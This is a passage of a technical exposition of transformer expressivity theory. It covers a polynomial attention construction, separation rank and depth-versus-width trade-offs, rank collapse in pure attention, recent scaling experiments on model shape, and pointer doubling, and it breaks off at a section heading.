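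A network of width one shows the pattern. Suppose all weights are 1 and all $n$ positions hold the same number $x$. The first layer outputs $nx^3$ at every position, the second outputs $n(nx^3)^3 = n^4x^9$, and the third outputs $n^{13}x^{27}$. The exponent of $x$ triples at each layer. The exponent of $n$ triples and then increases by 1, because each layer multiplies three copies of its input and sums the result over the $n$ positions. After $L$ layers, the exponent of $n$ is $(3^L-1)/2$, which is also the number of sums over positions in the fully expanded formula of any such network.

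### The weights

The construction gives each of the $H$ heads one coordinate block of length $d_{\text{key}} = d/H$, which must be odd. Each block has $m = (d_{\text{key}}-1)/2$ entries for a piece of a unit vector $a$, $m$ entries for a piece of another unit vector $b$, and a constant 1. One position in the first half of the text holds $a$, cut into $H$ pieces, and one position in the second half holds $b$ in the same way. All other positions are blank apart from their constants.

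| Layer | Query and key of head $h$ | Value and output of head $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the constant of the first block | combines the two halves of block $h$ |
| 2 | the first $m$ entries of block $h$ | copies block $h$ |
| 3 to $L-1$ | the sum of all non-constant entries in all blocks | copies block $h$ |
| $L$ | the same sum | adds $\mathrm{i}$ times the constant of block $h$ to a shared output coordinate |

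Here $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of −1. With three layers, the third is already the last. The value matrix in layer 1 acts on block $h$ as

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & \mathrm{i}I & 0 \\ -I & -\mathrm{i}I & \tfrac1n\mathbf{1} \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac1n \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $m$ ones. The factor $1/n$ applies only to the constants, since all $n$ positions hold one and their sum has to be 1.

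The lemma can use complex weights, even though actual networks have real ones, because it only has to show that a certain polynomial in the weights is not zero everywhere. One complex weight setting where the polynomial is nonzero is enough.

### Three layers with numbers

Take four positions, two heads and blocks of length 3, so that $m = 1$ and the width is 6. Let $a = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $b = (1,\ 0)$, whose inner product is 0.6. The input is

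| Position | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (holds $a$) | 0.6, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0, 1 |
| 2 (blank) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 (holds $b$) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 (blank) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

**Layer 1 sums the inputs.** Every query and every key is the constant 1, so every score is 1 and each head adds up the values from all positions. The first entry of each block becomes $w = a + \mathrm{i}b$ for that block's piece, the second becomes its complement $1 - w$, and the third stays 1. All four positions now hold the same vector:

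$$v = (0.6+\mathrm{i},\ \ 0.4-\mathrm{i},\ \ 1 \;\big|\; 0.8,\ \ 0.2,\ \ 1).$$

In layer 2, head $h$ takes the inner product of the first part of its block with itself, which gives $s_h = w^{(h)} \cdot w^{(h)}$. This is a sum of squares, without the conjugate used in the squared length of a complex vector. Conjugating one factor would break the later cancellation. Here $s_1 = (0.6+\mathrm{i})^2 = -0.64 + 1.2\mathrm{i}$ and $s_2 = 0.64$. Each head multiplies its block by its score and sums over four identical positions, which scales block 1 by $4s_1$ and block 2 by $4s_2$.

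The blocks are necessary because a head's query and key have only $d_{\text{key}}$ entries, so no single head can compute the inner product of the whole vector with itself. Each head computes part of it, and a later layer adds the parts.

**Layer 3 adds up the shares.** The numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ are not stored anywhere by themselves, since layer 2 used them only as multipliers. The complements make them readable. An entry and its complement add up to 1, so after layer 2 each pair in block $h$ adds up to $4s_h$. Summing the pairs over both blocks gives

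$$4(s_1+s_2) = 4(-0.64+1.2\mathrm{i}+0.64) = 4.8\mathrm{i}.$$

The query and the key both equal this sum, so the score is $(4.8\mathrm{i})^2 = -23.04$. Layer 2 scaled the constants of the two blocks to $4s_1$ and $4s_2$. Because layer 3 is the last layer, it also adds these constants and multiplies their sum by $\mathrm{i}$. Multiplying the result by the score and summing over four positions gives $4 \times (-23.04) \times 4.8\mathrm{i} \times \mathrm{i} \approx 442.4$. The general formula derived below gives the same value, $4^4 \times (2 \times 0.6)^3$.

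### The two recurrences

Let $S = s_1 + \dots + s_H$. Levine and colleagues write this as $\|\tilde v\|^2$, the squared norm of the part of $v$ that holds $a + \mathrm{i}b$. After layer 2, block $h$ is $n\,s_h v^{(h)}$, where $v^{(h)}$ is block $h$ of the vector from layer 1. Suppose that after some later layer $l$ it is

$$n^{\alpha_l}\, S^{\beta_l}\, s_h\, v^{(h)} .$$

The exponents $\alpha_l$ and $\beta_l$ then describe the whole state of the network. The next layer does four things to them:

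1. Summing the entry pairs over all blocks replaces the separate $s_h$ by their total, which gives $n^{\alpha_l} S^{\beta_l+1}$.
2. Multiplying the query by the key squares this, which gives $n^{2\alpha_l} S^{2\beta_l+2}$.
3. The value contributes another copy of the block, $n^{\alpha_l} S^{\beta_l} s_h v^{(h)}$.
4. The sum over $n$ identical positions contributes a factor of $n$.

The product is a block of the same form with larger exponents, so

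$$\alpha_{l+1} = 3\alpha_l + 1, \qquad \beta_{l+1} = 3\beta_l + 2 .$$

The starting values are $\alpha_3 = 4$ and $\beta_3 = 2$. To solve the first recurrence, add one half to both sides. The quantity $\alpha_l + \tfrac12$ then simply triples at each layer, starting from 4.5. In the second, $\beta_l + 1$ triples, starting from 3. Hence

$$\alpha_l = \frac{3^{l-1}-1}{2}, \qquad \beta_l = 3^{l-2} - 1 .$$

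At $l = 4$ the formulas give 13 and 8, matching the recurrences, which give $3\cdot4+1 = 13$ and $3\cdot2+2 = 8$. The exponent of $n$ grows as in the width-one network but one layer later, because layer 1 sums different vectors instead of $n$ copies of the same one.

The last layer sums the constants of all blocks, which turns the remaining $s_h$ into one more factor of $S$. The output is

$$\mathrm{i}\; n^{\alpha_L}\, S^{\beta_L+1} = \mathrm{i}\; n^{(3^{L-1}-1)/2}\, \|\tilde v\|^{2\cdot 3^{L-2}} .$$

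| Layers $L$ | Power of $n$ | Power of $S$ | Power of the norm | Degree in all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 81 |
| 5 | 40 | 27 | 54 | 243 |

The last two columns are always in the ratio two to nine because the construction uses only two ninths of the degree available to it. The other seven ninths come from multiplying by constants equal to 1, which doesn't change the result. The part it uses still triples with each layer.

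### How the imaginary weights cancel the norms

The sum $S$ contains more than the inner product of $a$ and $b$. Expanding the squares gives

$$S = \sum_k (a_k + \mathrm{i}b_k)^2 = \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2 + 2\mathrm{i}\,(a\cdot b) = 2\mathrm{i}\,(a \cdot b).$$

Both vectors have length 1, and the minus sign from $\mathrm{i}^2$ makes their squared norms cancel, so the output contains only one power of the inner product. An ordinary sum $a + b$ would give $2 + 2(a\cdot b)$, and raising that to a power would also produce every lower power of the inner product. Since $3^{L-2}$ is odd, $S$ raised to that power is still imaginary, and the extra $\mathrm{i}$ in the last layer makes the output real. The output equals $n^{\alpha_L}\big(2\,a\cdot b\big)^{3^{L-2}}$, with a minus sign when $L$ is even.

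The published proof leaves out one factor. Each block has $m$ pairs of an entry and its complement, so in layer 3 the sum over block $h$ is $m \cdot n s_h$, not $n s_h$. The two are equal in the example above because $m = 1$. The score therefore has an extra factor of $m^2$. The exponent of $m$ follows the same recurrence as $\beta$ from layer to layer, so the full output is larger by a factor of $m^{\beta_L}$. For example, with blocks of length 5 and four layers, this factor is $2^8 = 256$. The lemma still holds because it describes the output only up to a constant, and $m$ doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$. Dividing the query and key matrices by $m$ from layer 3 on would remove the factor.

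The complements are also unnecessary. Layer 2 multiplies the constant in block $h$ by the same $n s_h$, so a query that summed the $H$ constants would give $nS$ without the factor $m$.

### What a small error does

The same exponents that make the output grow also magnify errors. If $S$ is 1 percent too large, the output is too large by a factor of $1.01^{3^{L-2}}$. The output error is 3 percent with three layers, 9 percent with four, 31 percent with five and 124 percent with six. An error that enters later has less effect, since each remaining layer roughly triples a small relative error. In a five-layer network, scaling the whole output of layer 4 by 1.01 changes the result by about 3 percent.

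True differences grow in the same way. If $b$ is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the inner product rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the three-layer output becomes 2.4 times as large, and the five-layer output becomes about 2,360 times as large. Rounding can't stabilize such a network, because the inner product may take any value in a continuous range and the layers have no ReLU units to round with.

The size of the numbers is also a problem. For a thousand positions, $n^{\alpha_4}$ is $10^{39}$, which already exceeds the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold. Dividing the value matrices by $n$ from layer 2 on removes these powers of $n$, but makes more of the weights depend on the length of the text. These problems don't affect the proof, which assumes exact arithmetic, but they make this weight setting a poor candidate for what a trained network might contain.

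### Rank collapse in pure attention

A cubic recurrence also governs softmax attention, with nearly the opposite effect. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, study "pure" attention, meaning softmax layers without skip connections or feed-forward sublayers. They split the vectors in a layer into a part shared by all positions and the differences from it. If $r_l$ measures the size of the differences after layer $l$, then for one head

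$$r_{l+1} \le c\, r_l^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\,\|W_{QK}\|_1\,\|W_V\|_{1,\infty}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and the bars denote matrix norms. With $H$ heads, $c$ is $H$ times as large.

The cube comes from the softmax. The vector at position $i$ is $x + R_i$, where $x$ is the same at every position and $R_i$ has size of order $r$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ then has four terms. Two do not depend on $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. A third depends only on $j$, so by itself it would give every position the same attention weights and therefore the same average. Only the term that multiplies $R_i$ by $R_j$ makes the weights vary with $i$, and its size is of order $r^2$. These variations in the weights multiply differences of order $r$ between the vectors being averaged, so the resulting averages differ by order $r^3$.

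Unrolling the recurrence over $L$ layers gives

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sqrt{c}\,r_L \le \big(\sqrt{c}\,r_0\big)^{3^L}.$$

If $\sqrt c\, r_0$ is 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 over the first four layers, and to less than $10^{-11}$ after the fifth. All positions then hold practically the same vector, so the matrix of vectors is nearly rank one, which is why the effect is called rank collapse. If $\sqrt c\, r_0$ is 1.1, the bound grows instead, so the theorem guarantees collapse only when the weights are small or the positions start out close together.

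In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse far beyond that range. They removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and ran 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through them. The positions rapidly became alike in all three models, trained or untrained. The feed-forward sublayers didn't seem to slow this down, although Dong and colleagues warn that removing skip connections from a trained model gives those sublayers inputs they never saw in training.

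Their proof requires every position to attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extend the result to masked attention with a different proof. Their weights need only be bounded, not small, but the differences between positions shrink at a slower, ordinary exponential rate. With the causal mask used in text generation, every position can attend to the first one. If each permitted attention weight is at least $\epsilon$, the differences shrink at least as fast as $(1-\epsilon)^t$ over $t$ layers, up to a constant factor. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50 layers, $(1-\epsilon)^t$ is about 0.005. The guaranteed rate is slower when attention is restricted to nearby positions, because information from any one position takes several layers to reach the others.

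### Why the two results are compatible

Both theorems have exponents that grow like $3^L$, but the network keeps gaining computational power in the first and loses its distinctions between positions in the second. These results don't conflict, because the first theorem concerns the part of the vectors that all positions share and the second concerns how the vectors differ.

Levine and colleagues' network collapses completely in its first layer, after which every position holds the same vector $v$ ($r_1 = 0$ in Dong and colleagues' terms). Softmax weights sum to 1, so averaging $n$ identical values returns the same value, and a softmax head only multiplies $v$ by fixed matrices. Any number of further softmax layers therefore amounts to one linear map. Linear attention doesn't normalize its scores. The score is quadratic in $v$ and multiplies a value that is linear in $v$, so each layer's output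 is cubic in the shared vector it receives.

With the softmax put back into the four-position example, layer 1 averages instead of adding, so every position holds $v/4$. The heads of layer 2 copy their blocks unchanged, and layer 3 adds two constants of 1/4 and multiplies the sum by $\mathrm{i}$. The output is $\mathrm{i}/2$ for every choice of $a$ and $b$, so it no longer contains the inner product.

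This weight setting depends on the absence of softmax normalization, which limits how far the construction applies to ordinary transformers. Levine and colleagues defend omitting softmax by citing experiments in which a version of BERT without it did about as well as the original on almost all of a set of synthetic tasks. Those results are evidence that trained models can work without normalization, but they don't show that this weight setting would work with it.

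### What keeps positions apart in real models

Deployed transformers differ from pure attention mainly in having skip connections. Dong and colleagues expand a network with skip connections into a sum over paths, where each path either passes through one head or skips the layer at every layer. One path skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged, which preserves the differences between tokens. They prove that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse at any depth. Their simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so the proof shows that collapse can be avoided but doesn't establish that typical weights avoid it.

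To see which paths matter, they trained small networks on three tasks and then computed answers using only paths of one length at a time. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorizing labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding the outer points of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. But they trained each network as a whole and tested the path lengths separately, so a long path that helps only in combination with others would look useless.

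Later work mostly agrees that skip connections matter but adds conditions. In measurements from *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), rank was preserved with skip connections and fell from the first layer without them. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that skip connections generically prevent an exact collapse to rank one, but cites a preprint with conditions under which they fail to do so unless the weights are large. Very large query and key weights cause a different problem, entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how to choose the strength of the skip connections and the scale of the initial weights so that a network avoids both rank collapse and entropy collapse at the start of training.

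Wu and colleagues prove that layer normalization's effect on collapse depends on the value matrices. If these are orthogonal, meaning they preserve lengths and angles, the vectors at different positions still converge under fairly general conditions. With other value matrices, attention plus normalization can settle into states of any rank from one to full. Dong and colleagues had argued that layer normalization has no effect on collapse, but their argument treats it as one rescaling shared by all positions, when it rescales each position's vector by its own factor.

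Normalization can also make a collapse harder to undo. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) examines networks that, like the original transformer, normalize after each sublayer. Attention makes the tokens more alike at initialization, and once they have collapsed, normalization shrinks the gradient that reaches earlier layers, so training can't easily separate them again. In *Force without transmission* (2026), networks of 9 to 11 million parameters collapsed when the experimenters weakened the skip connection. Adding a loss term that rewarded higher rank produced a strong corrective gradient, but almost none of it reached the attention weights that needed to change. Strengthening the skip connection again restored the rank, but the loss did not return to the level of healthy networks.

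## From one weight setting to almost all: depth against width

Levine and colleagues needed the network in the previous section only as an example. They use separation rank to measure how strongly a network ties two halves of its input together, and they prove that if one weight setting gives a high separation rank, almost every setting does. They use this result to work out how much a network gains from extra layers and from extra width.

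### Separation rank

Divide the inputs of a function into two groups. The separation rank is the smallest number of products, each a function of the first group times a function of the second, that add up to the whole function. With two numbers as inputs, $xy$ has separation rank 1. The sum $x + y$ has separation rank 2, because it equals $x \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot y$ and no single product will do. To check this, let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1 and put the four sums in a matrix, with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $y$:

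$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two rows aren't proportional, as they would be if $x + y$ were a single product $g(x)h(y)$, so the matrix has rank 2. Each product contributes a matrix of rank at most 1, so for any choice of test points, the rank of such a matrix is at most the separation rank. For a network that reads text, each row corresponds to one way to fill the first half of the positions, and each column to one way to fill the second half.

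A function with separation rank 1 can't represent whether the two halves of its input are consistent with each other. If the function is a probability distribution, the halves are statistically independent. Levine and colleagues prove that their network has the same separation rank however the positions are divided into halves, because its layers treat all positions alike. Convolutional networks, which combine neighboring inputs first, have a high rank when the halves interleave and a low one when the input is split in the middle.

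### The rank of the norm network

With $L$ layers, the norm network outputs a constant times $(a \cdot b)^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda = 3^{L-2}$, the vector $a$ comes from the first half of the text and $b$ from the second. For two coordinates and $\lambda = 3$, the power expands to

$$(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)^3 = a_1^3 \cdot b_1^3 + 3a_1^2a_2 \cdot b_1^2b_2 + 3a_1a_2^2 \cdot b_1b_2^2 + a_2^3 \cdot b_2^3 .$$

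Each of the four terms is a function of $a$ times a function of $b$. With $p$ coordinates, there is one term for each way to choose $p$ exponents that add up to $\lambda$, so there are $\binom{p+\lambda-1}{\lambda}$ terms. A network of width $d$ with $H$ heads leaves $p = (d-H)/2$ coordinates for each vector, so width 22 and two heads give $p = 10$.

| Layers $L$ | Power $\lambda$ | Terms at width 22 | Terms at width 2,002 |
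|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 220 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 9 | 48,620 | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 27 | 94,143,280 | 1.3 × 10⁵³ |
| 6 | 81 | 7.1 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹²³ |

The rank is at most the number of terms. To reach this limit, Levine and colleagues choose as many test vectors as there are terms. The vector for the term with exponents $q_1, \dots, q_p$ has entries proportional to $\Omega^{q_1}, \dots, \Omega^{q_p}$ for some number $\Omega$ and is scaled to length 1. Apart from that scaling, evaluating the term with exponents $k$ at this vector gives $\Omega^{q \cdot k}$. The determinant of the matrix of these values is a sum of powers of $\Omega$, one for each way to pair vectors with terms. Pairing every vector with its own term gives a strictly higher power than any other pairing, so the other powers cannot cancel it. The determinant is therefore nonzero for all but finitely many values of $\Omega$,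 and the matrix of network outputs has full rank. At width 22, five layers give a separation rank of at least 94,143,280.

### Why one weight setting is enough

Without softmax, ReLU or normalization, the output is a polynomial in both the weights and the inputs. A matrix has rank at least $r$ if some $r \times r$ submatrix has a nonzero determinant. With the test points fixed, the determinant of each submatrix is a polynomial in the weights. If we choose a submatrix whose determinant is nonzero at the constructed weights, that polynomial is not the zero polynomial.

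A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. In two variables its zeros form curves, which have no area, and in any number of variables they fill zero volume. All weight settings outside that set have at least the constructed rank. The construction's complex weights do no harm here, because a polynomial that is nonzero at a complex point has a nonzero coefficient and so can't vanish at every real point. (The published proof adds up the squares of all the determinants, which could cancel at a complex point. Following a single determinant avoids the problem.)

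For example, the function $xy + w\,x^2y^2$, with one weight $w$, has separation rank 2 at $w = 1$ and at every other value except $w = 0$.

### Two theorems and a threshold

In the table, each added layer more than doubles the number of digits at width 2,002 but adds only a few digits at width 22. The narrow network has too few coordinates to sustain the faster growth. Once $\lambda$ is much larger than $p$, tripling $\lambda$ multiplies the number of terms by at most $3^{p-1}$, which is 19,683 for $p = 10$.

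The change comes at a depth of about $\log_3 d$, which is 2.8 layers for width 22 and 6.9 for width 2,002. For networks shallower than that, Levine and colleagues prove that almost all weights satisfy

$$3^{L-2}\big(\log_3(d-H) - L + 2 - \log_3 2\big) \;\le\; \log_3(\text{separation rank}) \;\le\; \frac{3^L-1}{2}\,\log_3(d+H).$$

The separation rank then grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For deeper networks, a second theorem bounds the logarithm of the rank between about $\tfrac12 dL$ and $2dL$, with corrections of order $L$ and $d\log d$. The leading terms depend only on the product of depth $L$ and width $d$, so by this measure adding layers has no clear advantage over adding width.

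The upper bound in the second theorem comes from counting monomials (products of input entries). The output is a polynomial of degree $3^L$ in the inputs. Each monomial is a part from one half of the text times a part from the other, so it has separation rank 1, and the rank of the whole output is at most the number of monomials. With $v$ variables, that number grows roughly like $(3^L)^v$ once $3^L$ is much larger than $v$. Because the network sums over positions, monomials can be grouped by the total power of each coordinate. This leaves an exponent of about $2d$, whereas counting every entry at every position would make the exponent depend on the length of the text. The base-3 logarithm of $(3^L)^{2d}$ is $2dL$.

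The first theorem rules out some shallow replacements. Almost every six-layer network of width 2,002 with two heads has a separation rank of at least 4 × 10¹²³. The upper bound implies that a three-layer network with two heads would need a width of more than three billion to compute the same function. But the bounds are too loose to compare neighboring depths, and they don't rule out a four-layer network of width 1,230, which is both shallower and narrower. Past the threshold, Levine and colleagues prove that a shallower network of polynomial width can have a higher separation rank than a deep one, but whether it can reproduce the deep network's function exactly is still a conjecture.

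### A bottleneck at the embedding

Both theorems assume that the input vectors can span the full width. A model that reads raw bytes has only 256 different tokens, so apart from position codes, its input vectors span at most 256 dimensions even if the network is 1,000 wide. *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) extends the counting argument to this case. If the embedding table has rank $r$, the inputs can be written with $r$ variables per position instead of $d$. The polynomial keeps its degree, and the logarithm of the separation rank is at most of order $L \cdot \min(r, d)$, up to logarithmic factors. Once the width exceeds $r$, adding depth therefore still raises the bound, but adding width barely does.

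Their experiments support this. They trained language models with 24 and 48 layers on the same text, with vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The deeper models began to outperform the shallower ones when the shallower model's width was near the vocabulary size, so this happened at smaller widths for smaller vocabularies. A small vocabulary also means that a passage of fixed token length contains less text, which could have explained the result. To test this, Wies and colleagues kept the 2,000-token vocabulary and restricted only the rank of the embedding table, to 500. The deeper model began to outperform the shallower one when the shallower one reached a width of 504.

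This may explain why Henighan and colleagues found earlier that image and mathematics models should be about ten times as deep, relative to their width, as language models. Image models often use a vocabulary of 256 pixel intensities. A similar bottleneck can arise inside a layer. In Google's T5-11B, the heads have a combined dimension 16 times the network's width. Wies and colleagues estimate from smaller models that an ordinary layout could match T5-11B with about 55 percent of the parameters.

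### What the simplified network leaves out

Separation rank no longer distinguishes between networks once ReLU or softmax is put back. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$ already has infinite separation rank. Each value of $x$ puts the bend at a different place, $y = -x$, and functions of $y$ with bends in different places are linearly independent, so no finite sum of products of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$ can equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$. One softmax head that reads two inputs can also have infinite separation rank. The upper bounds then fail, and so does the proof that a shallow network can't match a deep one. The step from one weight setting to almost all also fails with ReLU, because a hidden unit can stay at zero throughout a whole region of weights.

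Skip connections weaken the result less. Levine and colleagues prove that adding them raises the upper bounds only slightly. The lower bound still holds, since scaling up all the weights makes the paths that skip layers negligible.

Levine and colleagues defend dropping ReLU by citing a model by Press and colleagues that runs all its attention sublayers before any feed-forward sublayers. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.82, compared with an average of 18.63 for the usual order. This is good evidence that attention can do all the mixing between positions without interleaved feed-forward sublayers. But the model still had softmax and ReLU, so the result doesn't show that a network can do without them, or that separation rank predicts how well a real model performs.

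### What "almost all weights" says about trained weights

A network with random initial weights avoids the exceptional set with probability one, but training can still move the weights into a set of zero volume. For instance, a procedure that sets many weights to exactly zero always does this.

Trained weights probably do give the simplified network a high separation rank, but we can't infer much from that about what the network computes. Rank is the number of products a function needs, regardless of how much each contributes. In the example $xy + w\,x^2y^2$, the rank is 2 even at $w = 10^{-12}$, when the second term is negligible for inputs of ordinary size. Similarly, ten of a deep network's 94 million products might account for nearly all of its output. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so a shallow network could then still approximate the deep one closely.

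A high rank also doesn't make a function useful. A network with random weights has it before any training, when it can't yet predict words. The theorem describes how much dependence between inputs an architecture can represent, so experiments are needed to find out whether this limit affects real models.

### The test on trained networks

Levine and colleagues trained ordinary language models, with softmax, ReLU, normalization and skip connections, at depths of 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48. The models had 1 million to 600 million parameters, two heads per layer and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and each was trained for a million steps. Repeating the training runs for 11 of the architectures changed the test loss only beyond its third digit.

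Levine and colleagues compared models of neighboring depths at equal size. Among large models the deeper one won, as the theory predicts. Among small models the deeper one did worse rather than equally well, which the theory doesn't predict. They therefore took the crossing point, the size at which the deeper model starts to win, as the best size for a given depth. The table gives the width of the shallower model at each crossing, along with three curves.

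| Depth $L$ | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured width | 214 ± 6 | 308 ± 12 | 436 ± 20 | 572 ± 12 | 824 ± 16 |
| Exponential fit | 215 | 300 | 419 | 585 | 816 |
| $192 + 0.69L^2$ | 217 | 291 | 416 | 589 | 813 |
| Theory, $3^L$ | 729 | 531,441 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The exponential fit is a straight line through the logarithm of the width:

$$\ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L, \qquad R^2 = 0.998.$$

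The theory's threshold $L = \log_3 d$ is also a straight line on this scale, but its slope, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, is about 20 times the measured one. According to the theorem, the best width triples with each layer, whereas in the trained models it grew by less than 6 percent per layer. If the theoretical threshold were exact, every model in the experiment with 12 or more layers would be past it, where depth has no special advantage, yet 48 layers beat 24 once the models were large enough. The measurements support an exponential relation between width and depth, but not the constant in the theorem.

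Even the exponential form is based on only five points, whose widths span a factor of four. The exponential fits better than the quadratic in the third row, but the data don't exclude the quadratic, which passes within one and a half error bars of every point.

The choice between the exponential and quadratic fits matters for large models. Levine and colleagues combined their exponential fit with the usual parameter count, $12Ld^2$, and projected that the best model with a trillion parameters would have 95 layers and a width of about 30,000. The quadratic fit would give it about 177 layers and a width of 21,700. Levine and colleagues put the uncertainty of the predicted size at around 20 percent for 100 layers, but that figure covers only errors in the two coefficients and assumes the exponential form is correct.

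### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments disagree about how depth and width should grow. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 models with up to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted separate terms for depth and width to around 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling. The depth term is roughly inversely proportional to depth, and the width term to width, which makes the best width proportional to the depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared 152 shapes with 0.3 to 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew faster than the best width.

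The table converts these results to growth with the number of parameters $N$, taking $N$ to be proportional to depth times width squared.

| Source | Best depth | Best width |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | like $\log N$ | slightly slower than $N^{0.5}$ |
| Fahim and Karim | $N^{0.15}$ | $N^{0.43}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | $N^{0.33}$ | $N^{0.33}$ |
| Sun and colleagues | $N^{0.46}$ | $N^{0.27}$ |

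Fahim and Karim come closest to the old projection, but their evidence is uneven. At the largest scale, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, against 2.417 for one with 64 layers of width 2,816. Levine and colleagues' fit puts the best depth for a model of about that size at 54 layers, which this comparison didn't test. The best depths that Fahim and Karim report don't follow a steady trend, with 24 layers at 1 billion parameters, 40 at 3 billion and 32 at 7 billion. Their formula for the depth beyond which more layers do harm gives 19 layers at the width of their best 3-billion-parameter model, but that model has 40 layers. They ran each configuration once, and they list the 64-layer model at 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another.

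They also used the same peak learning rate for every shape. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that under some common rules for scaling up a model, the best learning rate changes with depth. A deep model can then do worse in a comparison because its settings suit a shallower one. They propose a rule, CompleteP, that keeps the best settings stable as depth changes. According to slides from Cerebras (2025), the chip company where several of the researchers work, CompleteP widens the range of efficient shapes and lets deeper models reach the same loss with less computation.

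Sun and colleagues find the opposite trend. Their best model with 50 million parameters had 40 layers, whereas Levine and colleagues' fit gives about 20. But their models took bytes as input, with a vocabulary of 256, so the embedding bottleneck may have limited the wider models. By the usual formula for parameter count, even an eight-layer model with 10 million parameters would be about 320 wide, which is more than the vocabulary size. Sun and colleagues also didn't equalize computation across models or tune the training separately for each depth.

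Liu and colleagues examined the layers of trained models as well as their losses. In Pythia-410m, an open language model, the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. Deeper Pythia models made smaller changes per layer, and the directions of changes in neighboring layers were only weakly related. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, though they can't exclude other explanations. If they are right, trained models use depth very differently from the norm network, where each layer triples the exponent it receives. Their fitted depth exponent of 1.2 is also uncertain by 0.3, and they acknowledge that exact proportionality between width and depth doesn't hold in practice.

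Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. McLeish and colleagues, in *Gemstones* (2025), released more than 4,000 checkpoints from models of many shapes with up to 2 billion parameters. They found that recommendations from scaling laws can depend heavily on experimental design and on which checkpoints are used in the fit.

Many developers keep the ratio of width to depth fixed. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory can't justify this as the best use of computation. Cerebras puts the usual ratio at about 100. A trillion-parameter model with that ratio would have around 200 layers and a width of 20,000, while Levine and colleagues' projection for that size has a ratio of more than 300. None of these experiments compared shapes above about 7 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter projection remains untested.

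## Tasks whose solvable length doubles with each layer

Experiments give conflicting results on how much an extra layer helps a language model. For tasks that follow a chain of steps, constructions show that one more layer can double the length of the chain a model can follow.

### Pointer doubling

Suppose every position $i$ stores a pointer $f(i)$, the number of some other position. A head can use this pointer as its query and fetch whatever position $f(i)$ stores. If it fetches the pointer stored there, position $i$ obtains $f(f(i))$, which is two steps along the chain. All positions do this at once, so after one layer every position holds a two-step pointer. The next layer looks up the two-step pointer stored two steps away, which gives four steps. In general, one lookup turns $k$ steps into $2k$:

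$$f^{2k}(i) = f^k\big(f^k(i)\big).$$

For example, suppose nine positions form the chain 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 6, and position 6 points to itself.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Two steps (round 1) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Four steps (round 2) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
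| Eight steps (round 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Position 1 reaches the end of the chain, eight steps away, in three rounds. In round 3 it reads the four-step pointer at position 9, which exists only because position 9 also updated its own pointer in rounds 1 and 2. The network does 27 lookups, while a step-by-step search from position 1 would do eight, but a self-attention layer runs a lookup at every position anyway.

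If the number of steps is not a power of two, the network carries a second pointer. For five steps, it keeps the one-step pointers until it has computed the four-step pointers, then reads the one-step pointer stored four steps away. That takes three rounds, the same as for eight steps.

### Repeated induction

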